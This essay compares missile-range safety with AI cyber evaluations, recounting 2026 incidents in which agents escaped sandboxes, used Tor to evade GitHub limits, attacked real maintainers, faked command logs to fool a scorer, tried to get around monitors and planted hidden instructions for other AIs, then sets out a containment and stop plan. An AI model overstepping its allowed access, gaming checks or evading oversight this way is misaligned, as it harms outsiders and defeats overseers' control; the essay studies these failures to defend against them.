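The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitor dedicated to the evaluation. The agent drew attention by using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. An ordinary connection to GitHub would probably have looked legitimate in a test that allowed internet access. If GitHub had let the agent sign up normally, AISI might have learned of the attack only from a complaint or from reading the transcripts afterwards. AISI accepts that a purpose-built monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

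On 3 August, six days after the alert, AISI told OpenAI about its model's part in the incident, and it published its report the next day.

### Prompts that ruled out the solution

Some tasks were impossible to solve within the rules. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's security blog, summarising AISI's technical report, explains that some runs on the new range received instructions written for the old one. These instructions barred the agent from a network it needed for the intended solution. AISI believes that near-impossible tasks lead models to use more "transgressive" methods, much as unsolvable tasks seem to have done at OpenAI.

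The faulty prompts do not fully explain why agents went out of scope, because this also happened in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed. The system prompt that Järviniemi and colleagues published included the instruction "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". That is reasonable in a test of maximum ability, but AISI gave this instruction to agents that had an open connection and no rules for using the connection.

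Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt and concluded that the models had broken no rules but found loopholes in them, like a genie granting a wish too literally. This is a fair description of how the prompt treated the internet, though a human tester who received a list of permitted targets would hardly assume that everyone else was fair game. (GitHub also confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service.)

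The faulty prompts provide better evidence against Schneier's view. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with those prompts. These are not the ten runs in which agents acted against outsiders. The rule was a mistake, but it was explicit, and the model usually ignored it. A sentence forbidding attacks on real people might therefore have reduced the harm without reliably preventing it.

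### Reruns in simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues tested something close to this. During a long run, an agent relies on a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code and edited it to make clear that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, using a simulator with no internet access to imitate the results of its actions.

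With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. The direct order worked much better than the evidence alone, but the model still disobeyed it 12% of the time, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. When the researchers asked the model directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. They think its reasoning favoured conclusions that let it finish the task, which agrees with Anthropic's analysis of its own incidents.

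The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
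| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome the obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

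The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. The AISI researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models took the task to be ordinary. An evaluator deciding whether to open a network would therefore be unwise to rely on the low figures.

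### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and searched for earlier cases it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that the first phase of security work was complete and that most evaluations could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work.

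AISI had promised three changes in August and says it has now made them:

- **Internet access:** Staff must justify it for each evaluation, and finer network controls limit what agents can reach.
- **Monitoring:** A monitor watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block out-of-scope actions.
- **Design:** Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit beforehand what it could do. They also check that the intended route to a solution works.

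The network controls will need the most care, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant only for packages. Checking that a task is solvable will not catch every network mistake, as the misconfiguration in Zero Energy showed.

The changes do not depend on knowing why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. AISI (2026) wrote on 23 October that evaluation environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". That is a higher standard than it applied in July, when the safety of people outside the test depended on the agents' restraint and on how outsiders responded.

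AISI and Anthropic have conducted the main investigations of the incident so far, and each had a stake in the findings. In August, AISI said it planned to have METR conduct an independent review, but the two had not agreed on its scope. By the time Järviniemi and colleagues reported in October, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and access it needed.

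## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the four range cases alongside the three from AI evaluation. The launch rules are a procedure rather than an event, so their row shows what should happen.

| Case | What bounded the test | Signal to stop | Who could stop it | How long stopping took | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Sands, 1947 | The edge of the range | The rocket flew south instead of north | Safety staff with a radio cutoff | No stop in time | Luck in where it landed |
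| Udairi Range, 2001 | An assigned target and a radio clearance | The aircraft lined up on the observation post | A controller on the ground | The abort call came seconds too late | Nothing effective; six people died |
| US launch rules | Risk limits and abort lines | The impact point crosses a line, or tracking fails | People the operator names, or an onboard system | A few seconds, allowed for in the line | Distance between the line and people |
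| Four flights, 2017–2023 | Corridors and abort lines | Lost data, a wrong heading or a broken rocket | Safety officials, or a computer on Starship | 78 seconds on Vega, nearly a minute on Starship, never on Ariane 5 | Distance from people, or a rocket that kept working |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Sandboxes with a shared package service | A security alert on 27 June | On-call staff | 22 days | Mainly Hugging Face's security team |
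| Anthropic, 2026 | A sandbox that testers wrongly believed was sealed | Traffic to the real internet, which nobody was watching for | Anthropic or Irregular | About six months from the first incident | Outside defences and chance |
| AISI, 2026 | A sandbox with open internet access | Data leaving through Tor | AISI's staff | An hour from the alert, but days from the first harmful action | Software maintainers, GitHub and a stranger |

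Most of the rows are here because something went wrong, so they can show how tests fail but not how often.

### Four common failures

Several of the failures began with a wrong setting that looked right to the people relying on it. An Ariane 5 carried the wrong alignment value, a contractor left Electron's error correction off, and Irregular left a connection open. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI nonprofit, thinks an outside auditor, or even a checklist meeting, would have caught Irregular's mistake. *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?*, Red Sky Alliance's reproduction of a TechCrunch article, quotes both Yoon and an unnamed source who says several outside parties already help review Irregular's environments.

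If the source is right, the Ariane's 90-degree setting matched its specification, so reviewing the setting against the plan was not enough to catch the error. Measurement is a better check. Radar could show the rocket's wrong heading within seconds, and one request to an outside website would have revealed Irregular's open connection.

In other cases, a warning arrived but someone discounted it. OpenAI's responders had traced the June alert to the right evaluation, but the on-call staff advised against stopping it. At Udairi, a casual remark from another aircraft reassured the controller, who might otherwise have called off the attack sooner.

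AI agents can also dismiss a warning. Claude Mythos 5 did not recognise the organisations vouching for the identity of the websites it visited, and the date on the systems was in 2026. It treated both facts as signs of a staged internet, although they were genuine. Anthropic reports that when security companies' scanners began installing its harmful package, the model concluded that they were scripted actors. Written abort criteria help because they apply whatever the agent or the person on call concludes about the warning.

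Most of the tests also depended on a single barrier. At Udairi it was a radio procedure, and at AISI it was the agents' restraint. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared a login for the package service, and agents found a way to turn that login into administrator access. Red Sky Alliance describes a similar case at another company, in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, used a leak in its sandbox to reach the internet. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the human-built test environments. OpenAI now says that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that controls should overlap without depending on one another. Standard 319 has a similar rule for the equipment that stops a rocket.

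The similar delays in the table have different causes. On a missile range, people or computers follow every flight live, so most of the delay comes from making the decision and from the equipment. Anthropic stopped its evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and nearly all of its delay came from not looking earlier. OpenAI received an alert within about a day after the agents took over the package service in June, but decided to continue. A faster way to shut down runs would have made little difference for either company.

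### A boundary without margins

A rocket can only fall where its speed and remaining fuel can take it. A small error in the calculation usually moves the edge of the hazard zone by a small amount, so engineers can add a margin to cover it. An AI agent's reach through a network doesn't depend on distance, so a single wrong setting can extend it from a few simulated machines to most of the internet, and no margin would cover an error that large.

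The boundaries of partial access are also hard to define, because each permitted service may lead to others. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. GitHub is an obvious place to find them, but Mythos 5 also attacked a stranger's project there. OpenAI's agents passed some of their data through a third-party screenshot service, which few people would have thought to list as a risk.

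But evaluators can remove a route by which the hazard could reach the public. Range engineers cannot stop debris from falling, whereas an agent on a network with no outside connection cannot reach outsiders through that network, however capable it is. While that boundary holds, it protects the public better than any danger zone. Evaluators still need a second boundary as a safety margin, so that one wrong setting does not let the agent out.

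### An agent that attacks its controls

A rocket's termination equipment has to survive heat, shock and faults, but an AI agent, unlike a rocket, might search its termination equipment for weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing.

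This changes what a reliability figure means. A stop that fails at random once in 1,000 flights will probably work on the next flight, but a stop that an agent has found a way around will probably fail whenever that agent, or another that has read its notes, tries again. Even 2,995 successful tests would provide little evidence of how the stop would perform against a more capable model, or one that had not yet had a reason to resist.

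The record so far is somewhat reassuring, because agents seem to have attacked whatever kept them from the flag rather than human oversight as such. The OpenAI agents that faked their command logs were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and AISI says none of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox. Unfortunately, a monitor that blocks an agent's commands can also keep it from the flag, and in Anthropic's replays Mythos 5 often tried to get around such a monitor.

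Keeping the stop mechanism separate from the system it stops, as ranges do, therefore seems even more important for agents. In a rocket, this means separate wires and batteries. For an agent, it also means that the agent has no account on, or route to, the machine that can stop it.

Evaluators can also use an agent's skill to test its containment. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, suggested that OpenAI could have asked its agent to look for weaknesses in the sandbox before putting the agent inside. OpenAI now plans to have its models test the isolation continuously. These tests can reveal weaknesses but can't prove that a sandbox is sound, because the model may miss a flaw or fail to report one.

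### What remains after a stop

A rocket still has to come down after its engine stops, whereas halting an agent's computation ends everything it was doing on that computer. Agents should therefore be easier to stop, provided that the testers can find every copy.

Rocket debris has no further effect once it has landed, but what an agent has published or stored can still matter after the run ends. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it. In AISI's evaluation, an agent tried to leave hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. Such instructions could set off new actions long after the run.

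Range engineers plan for what happens after they stop a flight, and their abort lines leave room for falling wreckage. Evaluators could do the same by stopping a run before the first action that would leave something behind outside the test environment, such as opening an account or publishing a file. This may be easier with an agent than with a rocket, because an agent usually has to issue a separate command to publish something, while a rocket scatters all its fragments at once.

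Stored notes are harder to prevent. An agent has to write files to do its work, and OpenAI's agents could communicate even through folder names. Testers can erase the storage between runs, but this does not stop agents from communicating if they run at the same time and share it.

### One launch and thousands of runs

A launch team prepares for months and then watches one rocket. If Irregular ran 5,000 simulations of 300 turns each in the 72 hours it may have before a model's release, the agents would average about six turns per second. No safety officer could follow them all the way one follows a rocket's position on a map, so software has to do most of the monitoring.

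Small risks also add up over many runs. At Irregular's upper bound of one incident in 10,000 simulations, 5,000 runs would produce an average of 0.5 incidents, with a 39% chance of at least one. At AISI's rate of ten out-of-scope runs in 122, about 410 of the 5,000 runs would go out of scope, though many of these incidents would be minor. The 800-fold difference shows how much the risk depends on the model, the task and the instructions.

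The FAA's limit of one in 10,000 covers expected casualties for a whole launch, and the nearest equivalent of a launch is the whole set of runs, not a single run. If an evaluator wanted at most a one in 10,000 chance of an incident across 5,000 runs, the chance for each run would have to be about one in 50 million. Nobody could demonstrate a chance that low by watching agents behave well, so the evaluator would have to rely on containment.

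Repetition has advantages too. Anthropic and AISI could replay harmful runs with one thing changed, whereas range engineers cannot replay a missile flight. Evaluators can also start with a few closely watched runs and add more only if those stay within scope.

A rifle range, where soldiers fire thousands of similar rounds, is a better comparison than a missile range on this point. But unlike rifle rounds, OpenAI's agents learned from one another, so the 5,000th run may be much riskier than the first.

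### Isolation or realism

Safety measures can conflict with measurement in AI testing in a way they rarely do on a missile range. Cutting an agent off from the internet may change how well it attacks, whereas sending fishing boats out of a missile corridor does not change how the missile flies. By August 2026, people who test and secure AI models were openly arguing about this conflict.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, wants controlled access for certain models. He argued in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers have to get as close as possible to the threat they are measuring. If a sealed test understated a model's skill and the company protected the model too lightly, the victims would also be people outside the company.

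Stella Biderman, executive director of the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, wants testing done on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any other. Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, would remove the routes from the sandbox to the internet and to other sensitive systems. Red Sky Alliance quotes both. Their proposals have precedent, since technology companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation to keep malware and untested software from harming anyone outside.

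TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) rightly notes that Irregular has a stake in the debate. But AISI, a government body, allowed internet access for much the same reason. Although Lahav defends giving models internet access during tests, Semafor reports that Irregular has cut it off entirely, at least for now.

Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that "we can't put this genie back in the box", because companies are already testing models on the internet, intentionally or not. This is a weak argument for continuing, because an agent can still harm the next person it reaches, whatever harm earlier tests have done.

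Lahav's argument is better, but it applies mainly when a model falls short of a danger threshold in a sealed sandbox and the lack of internet access might be the reason. If a model passes the threshold there, the company already knows that it needs the strongest protection, and internet access would add little to that decision. Evaluators could therefore run the sealed test first and consider opening the network only for the doubtful cases. The models that most clearly pass are probably the most dangerous to connect, and they would never need internet access for the test.

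Internet access can also distort a test's results. Once OpenAI's agents were online, they read about their own test and searched for its solutions. A criminal attacking a company would not find a published answer, so a score obtained this way could exaggerate the agent's skill.

Whether internet access is worth its risk depends partly on how often it changes a decision. At Irregular's rate, 5,000 runs would produce half an incident on average. If each model is tested with that many runs, and access changes the choice of safeguards for one model in 20, each changed decision would have to prevent as much harm as ten incidents cause to make up for the risk. That is quite possible for a model with millions of users. But the one-in-20 figure is invented, and neither Irregular's post nor AISI's incident report describes a decision that internet access changed.

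Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports another way to deal with a score that may be too low. Andrew Schoka, chief executive of the AI security company Hardshell, thinks researchers should consistently overestimate a model's abilities and add several layers of safeguards. A company could treat the result of a sealed test as the minimum the model can do. Some models would then get stricter filters than they need, and filters can obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found after the breach.

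A simulated internet gives evaluators some of the realism of the live internet without putting strangers at risk. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI test that used imitation open-source projects, so no real maintainers were attacked. GPT-6 Astra attacked projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in two of 500 when they prohibited internet access. Even at the lower rate, about 20 of every 5,000 runs would include such an attack.

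Models may detect that they are in a simulation, as Astra seemed to in other AISI simulations, and behave worse or better than they would with real targets. It is also hard to simulate everything a skilled attacker might use, including people who answer emails.

Biderman's position is also difficult to put into practice because the sandbox has to communicate with the computers running the model, which usually belong to the developer. A complete air gap would therefore require an outside tester to hold a copy of the model, which developers would presumably resist because someone might steal it. A sandbox that connects only to the model's own service is a reasonable compromise, though that service then becomes part of the boundary. Biderman and Yoon both think companies know how to build safer environments but avoid the expense, and Biderman doubts they will pay for enough protection until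 someone forces them to.

The missile ranges' Standard 321 puts containment first and accepts risk to outsiders only where the mission needs it, which is a sensible order for this kind of dispute. In cyber evaluations, this rule would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to connect an agent to the internet. AISI's new requirement that staff justify access for each evaluation comes close to doing this. Lahav could still make the case for access in a particular test, but he would have to name the result that a sealed or simulated network could not provide.

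### Two other models

Biological laboratories provide a different model of containment, with four biosafety levels that set stricter barriers for more dangerous microbes and procedures. Anthropic loosely modelled the AI Safety Levels in its 2023 scaling policy on this system. Speaking to Frenkel, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, compared AI testing to Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands.

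The laboratory model accounts better for what remains after an experiment. A missile range can reopen once the debris has landed and crews have cleared any hazards, but a microbe that gets out may multiply. Laboratory workers therefore treat waste and equipment as contaminated until they have sterilised them. Evaluators could treat the files and accounts that an agent leaves behind in the same way. The comparison is weaker on deliberate escape, because a microbe does not search for weaknesses in its containment as an agent might.

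Aircraft flight testing is more useful for deciding how quickly to proceed. Test pilots begin at speeds and altitudes that engineers understand well, then go beyond them in small steps, comparing measurements with predictions before each step. If something looks wrong, the pilot can usually slow down and land, whereas stopping a missile generally means destroying it. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similar gradual approach, based on clinical trials, for studying how AI affects mental health.

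Under a rule like this, AISI would have reconsidered internet access whenever it received a much stronger model. But the method depends on small increases in capability from one model to the next, and AI developers do not always provide them. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished.

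## A safety plan for one cyber evaluation

Suppose an AI company wants to know how well its new model can break into corporate networks before it chooses safeguards for release. It plans a campaign of 1,000 runs, with the cyber safeguards off, on a cyber range built by an outside partner. Fifty agents will work at a time, each for up to 16 hours and 2,000 actions, so the campaign will take about two weeks. Each run will cost $200, a little more than a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost on Zero Energy, for a total of $200,000. The safety plan for this campaign is an illustration that no evaluator has adopted, and its figures are invented except where they come from a named source.

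The company has no particular reason to connect the agents to the internet, so it puts three barriers between them and everyone else. The first is a sandbox whose only connection leads to the service that runs the model. The second is a firewall, managed by another team on separate hardware, that drops all other traffic. The third is a monitor that checks each command before the harness runs it. The prompt also lists the machines that agents may attack and tells them to leave everything else alone, but the planners assume some agents will disobey.

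### What the agents could reach

To find the hazard zone, the planners assume each barrier has failed and list what an agent could then reach. If they assumed the barriers worked, they would list only the simulated network. Each route has one named owner, who carries out the check and signs for it.

| What an agent could reach | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The internet, through an open connection on any machine | Network engineer | Try to reach an outside address from every machine, including the targets |
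| The computers that host the sandbox, through a flaw in the virtual machines | Security engineer | Have the model try to escape, inside a second sandbox |
| The company's internal systems, through the connection to the model | Manager of the model service | Send requests for anything except the model's output and confirm that they fail |
| Shared storage and software services | Platform engineer | Confirm that no two runs share an account or a writable disk |
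| Other runs, through leftover files or messages | Run manager | Leave a marked file in one run and search for it from the others |
| Anything that a password or access key opens | Accounts administrator | Try every credential in the sandbox on real systems |
| The monitor and the stop system | Safety officer | Try to log in to both from inside the sandbox |
| The partner's systems, or a stranger with the same name as a fictional target | The partner's engineer | Disconnect the maintenance link and look up every invented name |

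The owners repeat the checks before each of the 20 batches, because someone may have changed a setting since the last one. The harness will not start a batch until all eight checks have passed. Misconfigurations are common enough to justify this even in a two-week test. When Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had let a model compromise anything outside the sandbox.

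The escape test follows Anthropic's advice to its partners, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

Credentials need particular care because they can remain valid after the run that used them. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the three disclosures of July and August, suggests checking whether each machine's identity is limited to one system, purpose, owner and period. In this campaign, every credential expires when its run ends, so a later agent that finds one can't use it.

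The connection to the model has to stay open because the agent can't act without it. The company keeps the access keys outside the sandbox, as Anthropic recommends. A small relay program adds the keys to each request and otherwise only passes text between the agent and the model. The relay's owner probably has the hardest job on the list, because every other route can be closed.

### Eight reasons to stop

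When an abort criterion is met, the harness can block a single command, end one run, or halt the campaign. Halting the campaign shuts down all 50 agents and prevents new runs from starting.

| Trigger | Response | False stops expected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command addressed to a machine that is not on the list | Block it; end the run on the second attempt | 5 runs | $1,000 |
| An attempt to publish a file, open an account or message anyone outside the range | Block it and end the run | 5 runs | $1,000 |
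| An attempt to probe the sandbox, the monitor or the stop system | Block it and end the run | 35 runs | $7,000 |
| Loss of monitoring data | Freeze the run; end it after five minutes | 20 runs | $4,000 |
| A target that stops responding, or a task that has become unsolvable | End the run | 10 runs | $2,000 |
| Unexpected traffic at the outer firewall | Halt the campaign | 0.5 halts | $5,000 |
| Files or credentials from another run | Halt the campaign | 0.2 halts | $2,000 |
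| A complaint from an outsider, or use of a campaign credential elsewhere | Halt the campaign | 0.1 halts | $1,000 |

The company repeats each run it stopped by mistake, at $200 per run. A false halt spoils all 50 runs in progress and costs $10,000. These mistakes cost $23,000 in total, or about 12% of the campaign's budget.

A command to an unlisted machine may be a typing error, so the agent gets a second chance. An attempt to probe the sandbox is a reason to distrust that agent, and ending its run is enough. But if traffic reaches the outer firewall, the sandbox has a hole, and ending one run is not enough because the other 49 agents are working behind the same sandbox.

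The third trigger is the most expensive because the agents' task is to attack simulated servers, and a monitor will sometimes misclassify those attacks as attacks on the sandbox. A looser rule that halved the resulting false stops would save the company $3,500, which doesn't justify the risk of missing a real escape attempt.

Missing data is easier to handle here than it was on Electron's first flight. A rocket can't pause in flight for someone to repair the data link, but the harness can freeze an agent and its virtual machines for five minutes and then resume them. Before each batch, a script runs the known solution on a copy of the network to catch unsolvable tasks. During the runs, the harness keeps checking that the targets respond. Agents can also give up at any time with a command the engineers have tested.

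Correct stops also affect the test's result. Suppose the company ends 82 runs because the agents went out of scope, and the model succeeds in 551 of the other 918, or 60%. Nobody knows how many of the 82 would have succeeded by permitted means. If none would have, the success rate across all 1,000 runs is 55.1%, and if all would have, it is 63.3%. The company should use the higher figure when it chooses safeguards.

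A real problem may disrupt work far more than a false alarm. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its new models' reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. A company that has planned only for false alarms may be reluctant to accept that an alarm is genuine.

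### Stopping before the harm

A stop is useful only if

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>effect</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

The first three terms are the time to notice a dangerous act, the time to decide to stop, and the time for the stop to take effect. The last is the time between the act and the harm. A missile range allows for the same delays when it places an abort line.

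OpenAI's new targets allow 30 minutes for each of the first two steps. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators, which review the agent's actions and reasoning. The 30 minutes for an alert begin when the activity reaches the monitoring system, so they don't include any delay in collecting the data.

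Together these steps can take an hour before the pause has any effect. The harmful package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for less than an hour, but it ran on 15 real systems. A team that met both of OpenAI's targets could still have acted too late to protect any of those systems.

Faster human responses would not solve this, because the first of the 15 systems may have installed the package within minutes, and nobody could undo that. When an act is irreversible, the harm is effectively immediate once the command runs, so the only adequate stop is to block the command automatically beforehand.

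The monitor has to check every command, including the contents of scripts. If each check takes two seconds, 2,000 commands add 67 minutes to a run, making it about 7% longer. The company could save most of that time by checking only commands that look irreversible, such as uploads, but the monitor would then miss an upload that an agent put inside a script with a harmless name.

Staff have more time to respond when an agent is still working towards something harmful. OpenAI's agents took 76.5 hours to get from the internet into Hugging Face, and a pause within a few hours of their first contact would have prevented the breach. Still, 50 agents each taking 125 actions an hour would take 6,250 actions if staff needed a full hour to respond, compared with about 17 if software froze the campaign within ten seconds.

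The company therefore lets software carry out every stop in the table except the last, which begins when a person receives a complaint. After any stop, the agents stay frozen while the staff decide whether to resume, and the staff have no deadline.

The stop also has to take effect promptly, unlike Starship's. Besides cutting an agent off from its model, the stop system shuts down the run's virtual machines and cancels the run's credentials. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In drills, engineers measure how long the stop takes, up to when the last program on the last machine ends.

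### How many escapes to expect

AISI's agents went out of scope in ten runs out of 122. At that rate, a campaign of 1,000 runs would include

1,000 × 10 / 122 ≈ 82

such runs. With so little data, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 150, and the uncertainty is greater still because AISI's runs were not independent. At Mythos 5's own rate, the campaign would include about 209.

AISI's agents could simply use the internet, whereas those in the imagined campaign would have to get through three barriers first. Suppose each barrier fails to stop one attempt in 100, and the failures are independent. An attempt then gets through all three with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With one attempt in each of the 82 runs, the expected number of escapes is

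82 × 0.000001 = 0.000082

per campaign, or about one escape in 12,000 campaigns. Range analysts calculate expected casualties in much the same way, although an agent that escapes may not harm anyone.

The barriers may share a weakness. For example, an engineer might copy the same wrong list of permitted addresses into the sandbox, the firewall and the monitor. If a shared fault defeats all three barriers in one attempt out of 1,000, it adds 82 × 0.001, or 0.082, expected escapes, which is 1,000 times the previous figure.

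If engineers halved the failure rate of all three barriers, the independent part would fall from 0.000082 to about 0.00001, but the total would still be about 0.082. They would do better to look for whatever the barriers share. In the imagined campaign, three teams each write their own list of addresses from the signed plan, and no administrator has an account on more than one barrier.

The average of 0.082 escapes per campaign could also arise in two ways. If the shared fault appears separately in each attempt, about 8% of campaigns will have an escape, usually just one. If it is a wrong setting that lasts for the whole campaign, one campaign in 1,000 will have 82 escapes and the rest will have none from this cause. The company would prefer to find the second kind of fault with one agent running instead of 50, so the campaign begins with 20 runs, one at a time.

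The monitor may fail much more often than the assumed one time in 100. Axios reports a test of Anthropic's sabotage monitoring against 40 specially designed simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. If the monitor in the campaign missed half of all attempts, the expected number of escapes from independent failures would rise to 82 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.0041. That is 50 times the earlier figure, but still a twentieth of the risk from the shared fault.

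Anthropic's test involved a different task from blocking escapes, so the 50% is only a warning. More worryingly, the monitor missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials. An agent that happened on one of them could probably keep using it undetected.

### What clean trials can prove

Suppose the company borrows the FAA's figure for a launch and wants at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape during the campaign. If the campaign has 1,000 runs, that allows a 1 in 10 million chance per run.

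To show this by trial, the company would need enough clean runs to make a higher rate implausible. If the chance of an escape in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, that has to be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For small values of *p*, this is roughly 3/*p*. A rate of 1 in 10 million would require about 30 million clean runs. At $200 each, they would cost $6 billion, and the company would have conducted 30,000 campaigns to approve one.

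The stop system is easier to test. If it has to work 999 times in 1,000, as the strictest class of rocket equipment does, *p* is 0.001 and the formula requires 2,995 drills without a failure. Each drill only involves starting a scripted agent, triggering the stop and checking that everything has ended. At one minute per drill, a computer could run them all in about 50 hours, so the company has little reason to skip them.

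If one drill fails and no one can find the cause, the company needs about 4,740 drills in total to support the same claim. If the engineers find the cause and fix it, they have changed the system and should start counting again.

Neither calculation covers an agent that adapts, because the formula assumes the same chance of failure every time. If an agent in the 400th run discovers that a task it schedules on another machine keeps running after the stop, the earlier clean drills are no longer a guide to whether the stop will work in later runs.

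Clean runs have the same weakness. An agent may have stayed inside the sandbox because the task was easy, or because it suspected a test. A newer model may behave differently in either case.

Skilled attackers can find weaknesses that drills would miss. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. The imagined company hires a team to attack its monitor and stop system, and has the model under test attack them too. If neither finds a weakness, the company still won't know how often the systems fail.

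### Who may stop and who may restart

The evaluation lead knows the campaign best and is the most likely to recognise a harmless oddity. The lead also has a release date to meet and needs the results. Steinhoff was in a similar position at White Sands, and his expertise did not guarantee that he made the right decision.

A safety officer from the company's security department can read the same logs just as quickly but doesn't need the results. The officer should report to the board, and nobody in research or product development should decide the officer's pay. These rules would make the officer more independent, but not fully, because the officer still works for a company that wants to release the model.

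Independence alone would not have been enough at OpenAI. The on-call staff in June had no known stake in the results, but they probably had no written rule either. The officer in the imagined campaign has the table of triggers and is not allowed to waive it during a run.

An outside body has no stake in the release, but it may be slower and know less about the systems. Companies may soon have candidates for the role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But an outside body is not independent of a test it runs itself. AISI, for example, wanted realistic results from its own evaluation. In such cases, the outside body needs its own safety officer.

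All three people, including the partner's engineer, should have the power to stop the campaign, since a needless halt costs only $10,000 and delays the work by perhaps a day. Restarting is more dangerous, so it requires the consent of the lead, the officer and an outside auditor who receives a live copy of the logs. If one of them does not reply, the campaign stays halted. Waiting a week for the auditor could be expensive, so the company should pay for one who is on call throughout the campaign.

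The safety officer in particular holds termination authority, because someone has to be responsible for using it. The others may stop the campaign, but the officer must stop it whenever a trigger applies and the software has failed to act.

### Conditions for a restart

After a halt, the company can resume only when the following are true:

- Someone has found the cause and explained it in writing.
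- Engineers have removed the cause, and the model has failed to get past the repair in a second sandbox.
- Staff have copied the logs and storage as evidence, then erased everything the agents left behind and cancelled every credential.
- The officer has searched earlier runs for the same behaviour.
- The first 20 runs after the restart take place one at a time.

OpenAI had met only some of these conditions when it resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The second condition would have required the same model to attack the rebuilt package service before any new runs began.

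Someone may also wrongly dismiss a warning as a false alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes did this with warnings about flawed training environments, which left the flaws in training for longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. In the imagined campaign, anyone who dismisses a warning has to cite evidence, and a second person has to agree.

The company should also keep the transcripts out of later training. If training penalised a model for each blocked command, the model might learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. To reduce this risk, Anthropic modified the monitor it uses during training.

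### Telling the people affected

If an agent reaches an outsider's systems, the safety officer must tell them within one hour, even if nobody yet knows how it happened. The message lists when the agent had access, the addresses it used, what it read or changed, and which credentials to cancel. Some of these warnings will be unnecessary, but that does much less harm than warning someone late.

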